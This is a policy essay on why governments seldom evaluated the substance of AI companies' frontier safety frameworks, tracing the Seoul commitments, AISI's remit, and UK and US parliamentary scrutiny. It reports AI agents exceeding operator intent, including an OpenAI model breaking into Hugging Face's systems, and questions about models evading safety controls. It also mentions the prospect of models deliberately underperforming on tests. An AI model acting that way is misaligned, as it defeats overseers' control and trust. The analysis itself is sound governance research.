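# Why governments rarely evaluated the substance of AI companies' safety frameworks

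## What a safety framework is and what reviewing one would involve

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making biological weapons and automated attacks on computer networks. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework that September. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks.

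In May 2024 the UK and South Korea got sixteen companies to promise a safety framework each, and ministers welcomed the promise. But governments seldom said publicly afterwards whether a particular framework was good enough. The possible reasons are easy to confuse, partly because "reviewing a framework" can mean at least four different jobs, which require different information and powers.

### The usual parts

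Safety frameworks apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. After the Seoul summit, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It lists what a framework should contain: risk identification, thresholds, tests of models against those thresholds, safeguards and internal governance.

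OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, where AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In each area, the company sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra duties. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold would open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even during development.

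OpenAI assesses a model's capabilities with automated tests, for which it sets indicative scores in advance. It can then add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, staff test a version that hardly ever refuses a request. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which also reviews the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

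Other frameworks have fewer of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, though all twelve had some safeguards on release and some form of accountability. The Frontier Model Forum had earlier said that every existing framework included a commitment to restrict development or release, but only a handful existed at the time.

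Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if its rivals do not. It also concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It argues that third parties should, in the long run, determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

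### What the companies promised at Seoul

The promise to publish dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named the sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

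Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. It also agreed to set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each company was to publish a safety framework showing all this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

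The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. The text lists home governments among the "trusted actors" who should give input "as appropriate". Tech Monitor, a trade publication, noted at the time that the signatories had no common definition of the thresholds. At the close of the summit, however, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

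The extracts in METR's comparison show that the companies' thresholds are hard to match up. OpenAI rates a model High if it enables a "novice" to create a known biological or chemical threat, and defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled from medium-skilled actors, and gives an education in science or engineering as its example of medium skill. It rates a model High if it gives medium-skilled actors meaningful help with a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for low-skilled actors. OpenAI's novice is probably equivalent to Microsoft's medium-skilled actor, but the wording doesn't settle it. Meta uses a different measure, the extent to which its model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario.

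The number of signatories later grew from sixteen to twenty. By 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also listed the American firms Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax.

### Four different checks

In paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, the companies agree to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in three separate tasks: assessing the risks of the companies' models, the adequacy of their frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks. The text does not commit any government to doing any of these tasks.

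An existence check means finding out whether a company has published a framework at all. Content review means judging whether the commitments in a framework would be enough to keep risk acceptable. Compliance review means judging whether a company does what its own framework requires. Model testing means examining the AI model itself rather than the company's document about it.

The four are distinct. A company can comply fully with a weak framework or break a strong one, and a government laboratory can test a model for months without assessing the framework that governs it.

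### One clause under each check

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good example because a model has reached it. A model meets the threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

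On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then unreleased model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

For an existence check, the checker only needs a web browser to find out whether OpenAI has published a framework with thresholds of this kind. The checker still has to decide which document counts, because in May 2026 OpenAI published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with Californian and European legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Other companies are harder to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists what the twenty signatories have published, says that IBM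 summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on devices. Six more signatories had published nothing when the list was made.

A reviewer assessing the clause's content would have to decide how many systems count as "many", and whether a model that could break into a few water utilities, and nothing else, would stay below the line. The reviewer would also examine what lifts the halt. Read on its own, the clause ends the halt once OpenAI has *specified* a Critical standard. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's own leadership judges whether they do. The sample safeguards in the framework's appendix are for High capability only; OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Another provision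 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. One condition is that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, but OpenAI makes that assessment too.

To answer such questions, a reviewer needs the framework's text, knowledge of offensive hacking and a position on how much risk the public should bear, but not access to Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a short online commentary by an outside reader, is a rough review of this kind based on the document. It raises concerns about the cyber thresholds and points out that the passages on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A fuller review would draw on the company's threat models, which describe in detail how the harm could happen and which the framework only summarises.

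A compliance reviewer takes the wording as given and checks whether OpenAI kept to it, so the dates matter here. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

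Whether the duty to halt ever took effect depends on when OpenAI settled on its finding and whether a written Critical standard existed by then. OpenAI says that new safety and security requirements were in place before the restart and that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk for release. That may well be right. But on 28 September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs, so a reader could not look up the requirements in the published framework. A compliance reviewer would want the dated standard, the Safety Advisory Group's papers, and records of which training runs stopped and when. OpenAI holds all of this material, and an outsider would need its consent or a legal power to obtain it.

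Model testing checks whether Astra can do these things, without assessing the document. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra first got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, the company then assembled a test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

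A government that wanted to repeat this work would need access to the model with its refusals reduced, secure machines to run it on, and people who can tell a working exploit from a plausible one. OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra. But confirming every result would establish only that Astra had crossed the threshold OpenAI set. To judge whether that threshold is in the right place, a government would have to review the framework itself, and the test results would help little with that.

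### Who might have done the reviewing

The public bodies closest to this work either test AI models or oversee AI laws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, is the US government's centre for AI testing and standards. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. California's authorities oversee SB 53, a 2025 state law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents.

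AISI and CAISI have both worked on OpenAI's products. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), BrainAI Pro's summary of a company statement, reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks. A demonstration attack got past its protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI was testing safeguards against biological misuse every week, with access to tools the public did not have. This work was model testing that also covered the protections around the model. Because officials could get such close access to a company's systems, their reticence about its framework needs more explanation.

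### Seven explanations and what each predicts

Governments may have rarely evaluated the substance of the frameworks because they had little expertise or limited mandates, because the summits favored broad participation, because they were reluctant to endorse company texts, or because the texts were vague. They may also have depended on the companies' goodwill, or deliberately chosen disclosure over approval. Several of these explanations could be true at once. All seven predict that governments would say little about the frameworks' substance, so distinguishing them requires evidence on which their predictions differ.

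The first possible explanation is that governments lacked people who could judge the frameworks. If so, governments with the fewest technical staff should have published the fewest reviews of the frameworks' content, and reviews should start to appear as institutes hire. Small groups outside government should also find the task hard. A well-staffed institute that tests models in depth but publishes nothing about frameworks would count against this explanation without ruling it out, because someone who can break into a browser may not be skilled at judging a company's risk management.

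A government body can also have the staff to review frameworks but no mandate to do so. If this were the main cause, founding documents would assign research and testing but not the evaluation of company policies, and officials would cite their remit when asked why they had not done reviews. The strongest evidence would be reviews that began after a law assigned the task to a body whose staff had changed little.

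The summit explanation is that hosts wanted American, Chinese and Gulf companies to sign the same document, which gave them a reason not to grade those companies. If so, negotiators would have accepted less precise wording to gain signatories, and officials would have been gentlest around the summits and towards the companies that were hardest to recruit. They might not even have commented publicly when a company failed to publish. Governments with no summit to host would have been freer to criticise, as would the hosts once the summits were over.

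Officials may instead have feared that praise would count as an endorsement, which a company could cite after an accident. METR, which is outside government, shares this worry, and its list of frameworks carries a notice that listing a framework does not endorse its substance. We would expect officials with this fear to add disclaimers, give feedback privately, and publish general guidance on good frameworks without naming companies. If this were their only fear, they would withhold praise but still feel able to criticize, since criticism is not endorsement.

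If the frameworks were too vague to judge, independent graders would give up on many questions or disagree widely, and officials would have said more about the more precise frameworks. The frameworks do vary in precision. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, which someone could in principle check. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. The problem with vagueness as an explanation is that reviewers could have reported it as a flaw, so officials would probably at least have asked for more precise wording.

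One possible explanation is that government institutes depend on companies' goodwill for access to the models they test. Where companies grant that access voluntarily, an institute that publicly criticises a company could lose access to its next model. If this is right, bodies that rely on voluntary access should be more reticent than those that can demand information by law, and companies that have never granted access should face harsher criticism. Officials should also avoid criticism more than praise, whereas a fear of endorsing companies would make them avoid praise more.

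Governments may also have deliberately made companies publish their frameworks and left others to judge them. The UK government's announcement from Seoul contains some signs of this. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised "transparency and accountability", and Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". In the same announcement, though, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for further regulatory measures to accompany the voluntary ones.

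If governments deliberately chose disclosure as their policy, officials should have said so at the time, and later laws should require companies to publish frameworks without requiring anyone to approve them. Governments should also pursue companies that publish nothing or break their commitments. The evidence would look similar if officials lacked a mandate to judge content, because governments write the mandates. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to find out whether anybody considered giving officials that power and rejected the idea. A deliberate policy should also persist without the other causes, so officials would not comment on content even in a government that had the staff, the legal powers and no summit to protect.

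## What officials said and did when frameworks were published

In public, officials in London and Washington asked for frameworks, welcomed them, tested the companies' models and demanded explanations when something went wrong. They hardly ever said whether a particular company's framework would keep risk acceptable. The British record is more detailed and starts before the Seoul summit.

### The 2023 request and the list of nine processes

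Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what those policies might contain.

Officials listed nine processes. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is a safety framework under another name, and it includes preparing for a pause. Six more came from promises that many leading companies had made that July: testing models, sharing information, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, taking reports of vulnerabilities, labelling AI-made material and researching AI's risks. Officials added the other two themselves, on monitoring misuse and controlling training data.

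Some of this advice was specific enough that a reviewer could have checked a policy against it line by line. Officials wanted thresholds based on observations concrete enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. They also suggested that companies leave a safety margin below each threshold, tell the government when a model reached a threshold and what they planned to do, and report again before release. OpenAI's later cybersecurity threshold would probably have failed the first of these tests, because it left the word "many" undefined.

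But officials didn't present the list as a standard for grading companies. They wrote that they were not recommending any particular combination of policies, and that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. The purpose was to help "others" to "understand, interpret and compare" what the companies published. So the request made it possible to check whether companies had published their policies, and the list supplied criteria for reviewing the content without assigning anyone to review it.

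It is unclear whether any government office later compared the policies with the list, but people outside government did. Academics reviewed the 2023 policies, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which compared government guidance with company policy.

The guide is early evidence that the government deliberately chose disclosure, because officials wrote that other people would compare the policies. But officials might have written the same thing if the government had nobody able to judge the policies. They also acknowledged that the science of testing models was immature, and thought it unlikely that anyone could yet define a set of tests that would reliably detect every risk.

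### Seoul, Paris and the missed deadline

At the end of the Seoul summit in May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe". Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, talked about cooperation between national safety institutes and about low-power AI chips. In the UK government's announcement, neither minister said who would judge the companies' frameworks.

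The countries' part of the bargain mattered for reviewing the frameworks' content, because a reviewer can't judge whether a framework keeps risk acceptable without some idea of what is acceptable. The countries hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The Seoul commitments also singled out companies' home governments, those of the countries where they have their headquarters, as advisers on thresholds. Of the sixteen original signatories that AGORA lists, nine were American. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, and Canada, China and France had one each. The UK had none, although Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. The UK government, which did most to obtain the commitments, therefore had no special standing under them to comment on any company's thresholds, but nothing in the text prevented it from doing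 so.

The Paris summit was the obvious occasion to check the companies' frameworks. One aim of the summits had been to give companies a venue to present and improve them, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. But the French hosts had other priorities. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for the summit. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says of the promises made in Seoul that Paris "ignored them entirely".

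Officials had unmet commitments to follow up. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. A company could publish a framework and still fail this test, but METR's list shows that some signatories had not published a framework.

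Officials could have named the companies that hadn't published a framework without judging any thresholds. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI came close in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post about their research, where they wrote that developers had released "over 11" frameworks. They gave the figure to show how common frameworks had become, and didn't list the companies without one.

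Politeness alone does not easily explain why Britain said little about the deadline at the summit. The UK refused to sign the Paris declaration, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance, so ministers were willing to criticise a text in public and annoy the host. They may still have wanted to keep the companies cooperating. New signatories were still joining, and a public list of companies that had missed the deadline would have made joining less attractive.

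### AISI's paper on how to write a framework

Five days before the Paris summit opened, AISI researchers published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a long paper about the substance of frameworks in general. It brought together what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain, and identified emerging practices in three areas: identifying and assessing risk, mitigating it, and governance. The researchers offered it as an overview of work to date and a starting point for discussion.

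Buhl and her co-authors wrote the paper to guide people who write frameworks, not to assess any named company. AISI's post about it likewise describes an overview for developers. Of the four checks, the work is closest to content review, but they did only the preparatory part, which was to work out what good practice looks like. Readers still had to compare each company's text with the standard themselves, as they had with the 2023 list.

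We would expect general guidance that names no one both from officials who were afraid of endorsing companies and from an institute whose remit was research and testing. The paper is some evidence against the idea that nobody in government understood frameworks, since writing it required knowing the field well enough to extract practices from it. But collecting good practices is easier than deciding whether one company's version of them is enough.

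AISI's researchers acknowledged that this decision would be hard. In the same post, they recommend safety cases, a method from other safety-critical industries. To write one, a developer defines precisely what "safe" means for a particular system, claims that the system meets that definition, gathers evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. A safety case applies a framework's general policy to one model. A developer could write one to show that an upcoming model meets the conditions in its framework, then send it to a third party to look for flaws.

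Buhl and colleagues added that nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that frontier AI systems are safe, so nobody could write a full and correct safety case. The open problems included how to specify the top-level claim and how far to rely on capability tests, given that a future model might deliberately underperform. If AISI's specialists could not say what a complete argument for safety would look like, they could hardly certify that a framework would produce one. This doesn't explain why they published no criticism, because a reviewer can find a flaw in a framework without knowing how to write a perfect one.

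### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A complaint about Google next tested the British government's approach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document reporting how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) asked Google whether it had submitted the model to AISI or AISI's American counterpart. Google's spokesperson did not answer, although the company had given AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

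A six-page model card appeared three weeks after the release, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). One AI governance expert called the card "meager". A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

It was debatable whether Google had broken the Seoul commitments. Companies had promised at Seoul to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, including any role outsiders played, but the text sets no deadline for publishing a report on a model. Google called the early release a preview, while its critics said the model had in effect been deployed because anyone could use it. The critics accused Google of failing to comply with the Seoul commitments rather than with its own framework, but whether it had complied is still the sort of question a compliance reviewer would answer.

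On 24 June, an MP asked the technology department whether the secretary of state would hold discussions with Google about its compliance. The junior minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *Google* on 2 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. She said that AISI was in discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about implementing their frameworks. She also welcomed Google's plans to publish safety cases, and its recently published framework because it prioritised the risk of deception by AI models.

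A second, more pointed question, also from July, asked what assessment the secretary of state had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark answered on 7 July with the same two paragraphs. That day she also answered a third question, about how the government would get all signatories to honour their commitments. There she used the general paragraph and left out the praise for Google (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

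The minister, Clark, was asked for a verdict on compliance and gave none, but she volunteered her approval of two features of Google's framework. That was about as close as a British minister came to publicly reviewing the framework's content in this case. She did not say whether Google's treatment of deception was adequate, or what the safety cases would need to show.

If officials had kept quiet for fear of endorsing companies, the minister would not have praised a company's framework when asked whether the company had broken its promises. The reply fits better with the theory that officials kept quiet because they depended on companies' goodwill. But departments draft such answers to be safe and reuse them, so the wording may be weak evidence for either theory.

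Clark also did not mention whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI was part of the technology department, so officials there could have found out. The public learned the answer from Google at the end of August, after more pressure.

That pressure came in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, which the campaign group PauseAI UK published on 29 August. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by then, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, according to TIME. The page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, drawn from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. They accused Google of breaching paragraph VIII of the Seoul text and made three demands:

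- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should say which government agencies and other outsiders were testing the model, and exactly when.

Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. The third demand remained largely unmet because, in the statement she quotes, Google did not say whether AISI had tested the model before its public release or give any date for the testing.

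The signatories were much harsher than the minister, but they too addressed only disclosure and compliance. They did not ask whether Google had set its thresholds correctly or whether its safeguards would be sufficient. Politicians needed no technical knowledge to object to a missing report, which may be why so many of them signed.

### Questions to ministers in 2026

In April 2026, a UK MP asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government that the UK believed in regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, regulators deal with AI where it is applied, such as in a bank or a hospital, and pay less attention to the developer's own policies.

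After the break-in at Hugging Face that summer, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote on 4 September to Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI attending Cabinet. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), contained four sets of questions on AI safety. She asked what the break-in meant for the UK's own safety regime and whether the incident reporting rules were adequate. She also asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before deployment, and whether ministers still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient.

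To answer the last two questions fully, the government would have had to judge the substance of what companies had promised. Onwurah wanted a reply by 18 September. That day, the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) answered her questions about ARIA, a public research funding agency whose chair had taken a job at Anthropic, and wrote that the AI minister would respond separately on AI safety. No published reply to the AI safety questions has been found.

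Three days after Onwurah's letter, Narayan made a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He reviewed incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. He concluded that the models had been running without sufficiently robust controls, and that existing security best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The statement shows that the government was willing to publicly criticise how developers, and its own institute, had behaved.

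Yet Narayan mentioned neither the companies' safety frameworks nor the Seoul commitments. He measured the companies' conduct against advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency. That advice was an official standard, and he had nothing comparable for frameworks. He did not address the obvious question for a compliance reviewer, which was whether OpenAI and Anthropic had followed their own frameworks before the incidents.

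His later remarks were more general. On 23 September, he told another Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 12 October, he told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks, and he presented AISI's independent testing of models as a large part of the answer (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The public could not learn from such testing whether a company's plans for responding to a dangerous result were any good.

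The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which he had written to in September, pressed harder on this. It invited four companies to give evidence, and its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. Company representatives and AISI appeared before the MPs on separate panels on 13 October.

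The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that November, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The first was that the country had no definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Another was that nobody independently verified companies' safety claims. The MPs argued that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk society should accept.

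The first gap goes back to the shared thresholds that countries had promised at Seoul. Two and a half years later, a British official asked to review a framework's content would still have had no agreed national standard to judge it against. This makes officials' silence easier to understand, whatever their expertise. But governments were responsible for setting that standard, so its absence also needs explaining.

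### Washington acted on models and incidents

American politicians were less polite to the companies. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In their letter to OpenAI, they asked how the company had monitored the agent that attacked Hugging Face and whether its models had disabled or evaded safety controls. They also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before guardrails were in place.

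OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. He also said its answers revealed improper sandboxing (isolation of the test environment) and flawed security practices. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about how its agents had got past safeguards, as MLex's *US Senator Blumenthal questions OpenAI about Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation. Until then, the pressure had come from Democrats and state law officers, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

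These inquiries were closest to compliance review, though the politicians mainly wanted to know what had happened and whether safeguards had worked. The question about self-improving AI came closer to the framework's substance, because it was about the order in which OpenAI should build capabilities and protections.

Members of Congress don't need a company's permission to do their jobs, whereas AISI depended on companies voluntarily giving it access to models. The members' bluntness is therefore consistent with the idea that institutes stayed quiet because they depended on companies' goodwill. It is weak evidence, because elected politicians are usually blunter than civil servants, and an incident on this scale makes a company easy to criticize.

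The US administration went further than writing letters on 12 June 2026, when it suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August, senators complained in the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that outsiders couldn't see the reasoning behind such decisions. They called the process "black-box" and warned that sudden disruptions could drive customers to Chinese models. An administration willing to suspend a leading company's models was not too timid to criticise that company's framework, and suspension was a more direct tool than criticism.

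### Other governments and the international report

A group of experts commissioned jointly by governments wrote the most substantial official publications that compared frameworks. At the Seoul summit, countries resolved to support further editions of the international scientific report on AI risk, and two later publications in that series discuss frameworks.

The first, a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), counted at least twelve companies with frameworks. It noted that many frameworks did not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their potential real-world effects. This is a serious criticism of the frameworks' content, because a threshold is hard to justify without some account of the harm that would follow from crossing it. The report also cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently.

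In February 2026, the main *International AI Safety Report 2026* described in more detail how the frameworks differ. Companies define their risk tiers differently, test their models at different intervals, and leave different margins between the test result that triggers an alert and the threshold itself. In the worst case, some would delete a model's weights, while others would only pause development.

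Someone reviewing the frameworks' content would start from differences like these. But the experts described the frameworks as a group, using words such as "most", "many" and "a minority", and did not say which approach would be adequate. They also wrote as independent experts, so no government had to endorse their criticisms. A government could therefore pass on the findings at little risk. In its *Second key update* (2025), for example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the key findings on its website, including one that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed", and noted that independent experts had written them.

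France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all signed the ministerial statement at Seoul, in which they also promised to work with companies on appropriate safeguards. France later left the frameworks off the programme for the Paris summit. The British and American record doesn't show how the other four governments later treated individual frameworks, or what happened to the subject at the February 2026 summit in India. South Korea's record would be the most informative of the four, because the country co-hosted the Seoul summit and is home to two of the signatory companies, Naver and Samsung.

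### What officials may have said in private

The public record shows that published reviews were rare, but officials may still have read the frameworks or told companies privately that their frameworks were weak. Clark's answers refer to continuing discussions between AISI and every major developer, and the Seoul text provides for such conversations. In it, companies agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that they could not publish.

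We don't know how far those discussions went. Clark said they were about the "implementation" of frameworks, which suggests that AISI talked to companies about putting their policies into practice. An AISI researcher in such a meeting could easily have gone on to discuss whether a threshold was too high, but a minister's one-word description is weak evidence of what was said. A later change to a framework wouldn't prove that AISI had asked for it, because companies revise these documents for many reasons and don't have to say who prompted the changes.

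If AISI was privately giving companies detailed criticism, a shortage of expertise can't be the main reason for its public silence, and a fear of endorsing companies or of losing access becomes more likely. If the meetings covered only timetables and testing arrangements, a shortage of expertise or a narrow mandate remains a good explanation. Minutes or correspondence would help show what the meetings covered. Without them, a member of the public who wanted to know in July 2025 whether Google's framework was good enough had only a minister's statement that the government welcomed it.

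## What safety institutes were set up to do, and the wish not to endorse companies

AISI was the British body best placed to tell the public more about Google's framework than the minister had, because its staff tested frontier models and were already in discussions with every major developer. It stayed silent, perhaps because the government never meant it to judge company policies or because it did not want to seem to vouch for a company.

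### What the government asked AISI to do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023) gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would start with three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on how to make them safe, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

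Officials wrote that the institute was "not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Its evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", and it would not be responsible for decisions about releasing a model. In the paper's definitions, they added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment.

These limits are about AI systems. Officials did not forbid the institute to assess companies' safety policies, but they did not ask it to either, although the government had published its guide to those policies only days earlier. They mentioned the guide for its advice on outside testing.

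Some of the work officials listed comes close to reviewing the content of frameworks. The institute was to study how well safeguards work and whether cybersecurity measures are adequate, and a framework largely consists of promises about safeguards and security. Officials also suggested that the institute might develop ways to verify compliance with "regulatory frameworks", but they meant the laws of the UK and other countries, not the companies' own documents. They expected the institute's activities to change with the field, as long as those activities served its mission. An AISI researcher who wanted to review a framework in 2024 could probably have used this paper to justify doing so, but nothing in it would have prompted a review.

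### The new name and the promised law

On 14 February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the government announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, with a revised remit. In a letter to Chi Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

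Kyle did not mention the frameworks, although the deadline for publishing them had passed two weeks before. The narrower remit can't explain why AISI said so little about them. If anything, it brought the institute's work closer to the frameworks, which largely cover the subjects he kept. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has no category for bias, which he dropped. Kyle also asked the institute to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

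In its reply to a report by the Commons science committee, the government agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary from a technology law society. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. AISI would therefore have remained the companies' partner even under this plan.

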